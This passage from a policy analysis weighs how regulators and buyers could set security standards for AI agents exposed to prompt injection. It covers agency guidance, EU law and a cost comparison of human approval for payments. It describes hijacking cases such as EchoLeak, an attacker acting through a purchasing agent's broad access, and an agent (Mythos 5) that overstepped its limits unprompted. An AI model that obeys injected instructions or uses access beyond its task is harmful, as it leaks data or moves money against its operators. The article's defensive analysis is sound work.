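David C's simplest design rule, which comes from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that when a model reads something from another party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. A stranger can't search a company's mailbox or send mail in its name, so an assistant reading a stranger's email shouldn't be able to either. He also recommends marking outside text, which makes attacks somewhat harder, and logging the model's tool calls, because an attacker will probably need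 several tries and the failed calls may reveal the attack. He tells buyers to be wary of any product whose seller claims it can "stop" prompt injection.

David C fears a repeat of what happened with SQL injection. Those attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites relied on databases but few had protected them, and it took a decade of breaches before better defaults became common. The comparison may be too hopeful, because website owners had a complete fix and only needed to adopt it.

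### Joint guidance on agents

The NCSC and five agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States gave stricter advice in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026). The Australian centre published the guidance, and CISA (2026), the American agency for cyber and infrastructure security, announced it on 1 May 2026. The agencies recommend using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks and never giving an agent broad or unrestricted access. They also suggest first asking whether a repetitive task needs an agent or could be dropped altogether.

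In one of their scenarios, a company lets an agent manage purchasing. To save trouble, the company gives it wide access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once. An attacker then compromises a minor tool the agent uses and can now change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because the agent's own account did everything. A better-trained model might have refused some of the attacker's requests, but it would still have had far more access than it needed.

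The agencies recommend some training, such as in simulated environments and on examples of attacks, but they advise against relying on any single defence. Their most useful recommendation is that the people who design or operate the system, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval. OpenAI's Atlas browser would fall short of this if its model determines when to request confirmation, as GPT-5.6 does. The agencies also want to stop agents from changing their own privileges or writing to the logs that record their actions.

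ASD's ACSC and its partners advise limiting agents to non-sensitive tasks, but they also recommend controls for high-stakes actions, such as requiring a person to approve them. These recommendations are easier to reconcile if the limit applies to what an agent may do without supervision. Read literally, the limit would rule out an email agent at almost any company, since mailboxes are full of sensitive data. Safety training alone can't satisfy the advice under either reading.

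### The EU's AI Act

In the European Union, some requirements are law, though most don't apply yet. Article 15 of the AI Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They must be resilient against outsiders who try to change their behavior by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, providers must have measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks, including inputs designed to make the model err.

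Training could count as prevention, but it doesn't alert anyone to a successful attack or repair the damage. A vendor with no other measures would probably struggle to show compliance with the EU AI Act. Compliance is hard to judge more definitely because the Act sets no maximum attack success rate, and Article 15 leaves the measurement of robustness to benchmarks that the Commission is supposed to encourage. Nolte et al., in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), point out that a model's output can change unexpectedly with or without an attacker. They find shortcomings in Article 15 and want the coming technical standards to connect its legal terms to machine-learning research.

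The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed these duties until December 2027 at the earliest. The aim was to have the necessary standards ready first, according to the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026). A system already on the market when the rules start will be mostly exempt until its design changes significantly.

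Many email and payments agents will fall outside the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The high-risk areas include biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment and border control, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A tool that scores CVs for recruiters should therefore come under Article 15, but an ordinary office assistant probably won't.

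### Known vulnerabilities and the duty to report

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* will affect far more of these products because it covers most software and hardware that connects to a device or network. Chapter I also covers remote processing that a product needs for one of its functions, so the maker of an email program can't avoid the Act by running its language model on a server. The news site Forkast also interprets the Act as covering AI agents.

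Where the requirement applies, manufacturers must sell products "without known exploitable vulnerabilities", meaning weaknesses that an adversary could use effectively "under practical operational conditions". A literal reading might ban most email agents, because developers report in their system cards how often attackers hijack their models. Authorities seem more likely to treat a specific working attack, such as EchoLeak, as the vulnerability, and a model's general susceptibility as a risk that the manufacturer must manage. They won't have to decide before the rule takes effect in December 2027.

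On both interpretations, training is a weak answer for an agent with valuable access, because it makes successful attacks rarer but leaves the weakness there for an attacker who keeps trying. Removing the agent's ways of sending data out makes the same weakness much less useful to an attacker. For some products that can't meet a requirement, the European Commission's *FAQs on the CRA* suggest limiting the intended purpose to trusted environments or informing users of the risk. A vendor could try restricting an email agent to internal mail. Warning users would help much less, since they can't see the hidden text either.

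According to the law firm Freshfields in *Product Risks Today* (2026), the Commission's July guidance means vendors also won't be able to leave a known flaw unfixed because of cost or commercial strategy alone. They may sometimes justify a short delay, for example to fix several flaws in one release. Freshfields adds that revised product-liability rules apply to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. Under these rules, a manufacturer that can still update a product may be liable for a defect caused by its failure to supply a security update.

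NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) confirms that the Act's reporting rules have applied since 11 September. Manufacturers must report severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, and they cannot meet this duty by training a model. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of finding out and a full notification within 72 hours, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page on reporting.

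This reporting duty would have revealed little about most of the leaks from shipped assistants. A vulnerability counts as actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it without the owner's permission. Researchers found EchoLeak and ShadowLeak, and no criminal is known to have used either, so Microsoft and OpenAI probably wouldn't have had to report them. The theft from the wallet linked to Grok would much more clearly have required a report, provided the product fell under the Act.

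Under Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act, a high-risk AI system that meets that Act's requirements also counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act. It must still meet Article 15's accuracy and robustness requirements. Those would presumably matter for an agent that oversteps without being attacked, as Mythos 5 did in July, so a cybersecurity assessment alone shouldn't be enough for such an agent.

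### American work and the OWASP lists

American work on standards is less advanced. NIST warns that many agents are vulnerable to hijacking, and its AI centre, CAISI, has run experiments on how to measure the risk. But neither these experiments nor the public consultation NIST opened in January 2026 created a requirement for vendors. The export controls on Fable 5 in June were binding, but they applied to individual models and set no general test for other companies.

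OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of software risks, publishes one list for language-model applications, where prompt injection ranks first, and another for agents. The six agencies recommend OWASP's material for working out what attackers might try, though they warn that existing frameworks may miss some attacks specific to agents. The lists don't set a standard to pass, so a vendor can't use safety training, or anything else, to prove compliance with them.

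| Rule or guidance | Status in early December 2026 | Could safety training alone satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| NCSC and joint agency guidance | Advice | No |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Applies from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, and from 2 August 2028 to those in regulated products | Probably not |
| Cyber Resilience Act, product rules | Apply from 11 December 2027 | Probably not for agents, perhaps for a simple chatbot |
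| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting | Applies since 11 September 2026 | No |
| NIST and CAISI work on agents | Research and consultation | No requirement to satisfy yet |
| OWASP lists | Voluntary | No pass mark |

### The standard each reading implies

None of these documents gives a buyer a complete test for an AI product. A regulator or buyer who accepts the claim about current alignment still has to choose a standard, and their choice depends on how they interpret the claim.

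If training alone is not enough, vendors have to add safeguards and show how much those safeguards help. They should publish attack success rates with the safeguards on and off for each product surface, such as the browser, email and coding, and state the number of attempts. Anthropic already does much of this. Independent testers should also attack the complete product and have time to revise their attacks after each failure. Vendors would need to repeat the tests for each new model, since a newer model can be easier to hijack than the one it replaces.

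The main difficulty is that the tests may not be good enough to rely on this heavily. ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that existing evaluations only partly reflect real use and that small changes in wording can alter their results. They consider it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent's security reliably when the tests have such gaps. A regulator therefore shouldn't treat a pass as proof that the product is safe.

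If training plus the usual safeguards is not enough, better test results shouldn't satisfy the regulator. The vendor has to assume that some attacks will succeed and limit the damage. Under the principle of least privilege, an agent gets only the access its current task needs and loses that access when the task ends. Ordinary software holds every irreversible action until a person approves it. An inspector can check much of this from a list of permissions, as with Meta's Rule of Two.

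Incident reporting is particularly important under this reading, because a regulator who expects some attacks to succeed needs to know how many do. Reports would be more useful if they also covered serious attacks that researchers have demonstrated on shipped products, which the EU's reporting duty seems to leave out. Vendors would also need logs good enough to detect thefts, since they can only report the ones they notice.

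If no design using a current model is safe enough, the standard is to leave the work to people or conventional software. Ruling out models in every product would be excessive, because a hijacked agent can do little under some designs. The standard makes more sense for a particular task whose owner can't tolerate the remaining risk, which is how David C applies it.

### Three products compared

| | Public chatbot without tools | Email agent | Payments agent |
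|---|---|---|---|
| Worst likely outcome | A dangerous answer | A leaked mailbox or false messages in the company's name | Money sent to a criminal |
| Standard if training alone is not enough | Published jailbreak rates, and classifiers for dangerous subjects | Published injection rates and an adaptive test of the whole product | The same, with attacks hidden in invoices |
| Standard if training plus safeguards is not enough | Vetted users for the most dangerous abilities | Drafts only, or a person approves each message | Fixed limits, and a person approves new accounts |
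| Standard if no design is enough | No release of models with those abilities | No agent that reads outside mail | No agent with any power to pay |

Safety training and some logging are probably enough for a chatbot that answers questions about a shop's opening hours, because it has no private data to leak and a bad answer would mostly be an embarrassment. A chatbot that could explain how to make a weapon needs strong classifiers, and perhaps a check on who is using it, since least privilege can't make the answer harmless. In November 2026, Anthropic paused general releases until its classifiers improve, in effect applying the no-deployment standard to its next models.

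The email agent needs stricter limits, even though its answers may be harmless. Under David C's rule about privileges, it could do many things while reading a colleague's message, but it couldn't search the mailbox or send anything while reading a stranger's. Many companies would find this inconvenient, since replying to strangers is much of what they want from the agent. A reasonable compromise is to let the agent write a draft and have ordinary software send it only after an employee clicks to approve. The employee should see the real recipients and attachments, because a hijacked model could write a misleading summary of them. The vendor must also block hidden ways for data to leave, such as the image request in EchoLeak, which no approval button would have covered. If some documents are too valuable to risk even with these protections, the company should keep them where the agent can't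 reach them.

The payments agent may be easier to protect than the email agent, even though it sounds like the most dangerous of the three. A program can check an account number and an amount against fixed rules, but it can't use a simple rule to detect a sentence that gives away a trade secret. The company can have the agent prepare payments while separate software refuses any that exceed a limit or go to an unknown account. This offers little protection if the agent can change the list of known accounts.

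Human approval doesn't have to be expensive either. Suppose an agent pays 2,000 invoices a month, 20 of them contain an attack, and each successful attack costs $50,000. A person needs two minutes to check a payment and costs $40 an hour. (All of these figures are invented.)

| | Per month |
|---|---|
| Expected loss if 0.2% of attacks succeed, Opus 5's rate on Gray Swan's July benchmark | $2,000 |
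| Expected loss if 9.77% succeed, the automated attacker's rate against Opus 4.8 | about $98,000 |
| Cost of checking all 2,000 payments | about $2,700 |
| Cost of checking only 100 payments to new or changed accounts | about $130 |

At the low attack rate, checking every payment costs slightly more than it could save. At the high rate, it is well worth the cost, but the company can't know in advance how skilled its attackers will be. Checking only new and changed accounts is worthwhile at both rates, provided it stops most of the thefts. Phoning the supplier is a safer check than reading the agent's explanation. A call would take longer than the two minutes allowed, but even at half an hour each, 100 checks would cost only $2,000. The company also needs the spending limit, because these checks would still leave it exposed to false invoices from real suppliers.

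The agencies add that when several agents share the work of approving a payment, it can be hard to tell which one made a mistake. The company should therefore name a person responsible for the agents' errors.

### The case for lighter rules

Strict limits make agents less useful even when no one attacks. An agent that only drafts email saves less time than one that sends it, and a company that follows the agencies' advice literally may lose most of the benefit. Known losses are also small so far. A supporter of lighter rules could reasonably argue that companies should decide how much risk to take, as they do with ordinary email.

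Poor security also discourages organisations from using agents that could benefit them. According to the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, many organisations delay or abandon agents and cite the lack of strong security standards as a reason. It thinks the problem is worst in US government agencies, where it also blames a risk-averse culture. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on the dangers of AI, told NIST that companies and the public would adopt agents more readily once developers had dealt with the deeper security problems. If so, a credible standard could increase the use of agents, which is some reason to have one, though not to make it burdensome.

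A better argument for light rules is that security repairs must be quick. In *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance*, the Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, welcomes changes that make routine fixes less likely to trigger disproportionate paperwork. OpenAI retrained the agent in Atlas after finding a new class of attacks, and users would have been exposed for longer if the retrained model had needed a new certificate before release. But retraining can also make a model worse in other ways, as it did with GPT-6.2's resistance to jailbreaks. Regulators could let vendors release an urgent repair immediately and require the full tests soon afterwards. Limits on permissions would delay a repair much less, because they can stay the same when the model changes.

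Stricter rules can also give false assurance. A ban on known vulnerabilities gives vendors a slight incentive not to look for them, although the Cyber Resilience Act partly counters this by requiring a risk assessment. Under the Commission's FAQs, manufacturers may also plan for weaker attackers in products meant for private consumers than in those meant for critical infrastructure. That is sensible for a router, but less so when a household assistant and a power company's assistant run on the same model, because an attacker can practise on the household assistant before using the same attack on the power company's.

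The EU had a fair reason to postpone Article 15, since it is hard for vendors to meet, or inspectors to check, an "appropriate" level of security until someone defines it. But regulators could already require some protections without a new benchmark, such as having a person approve an agent's payments to new accounts. A bank could check compliance by trying to make such a payment without approval.
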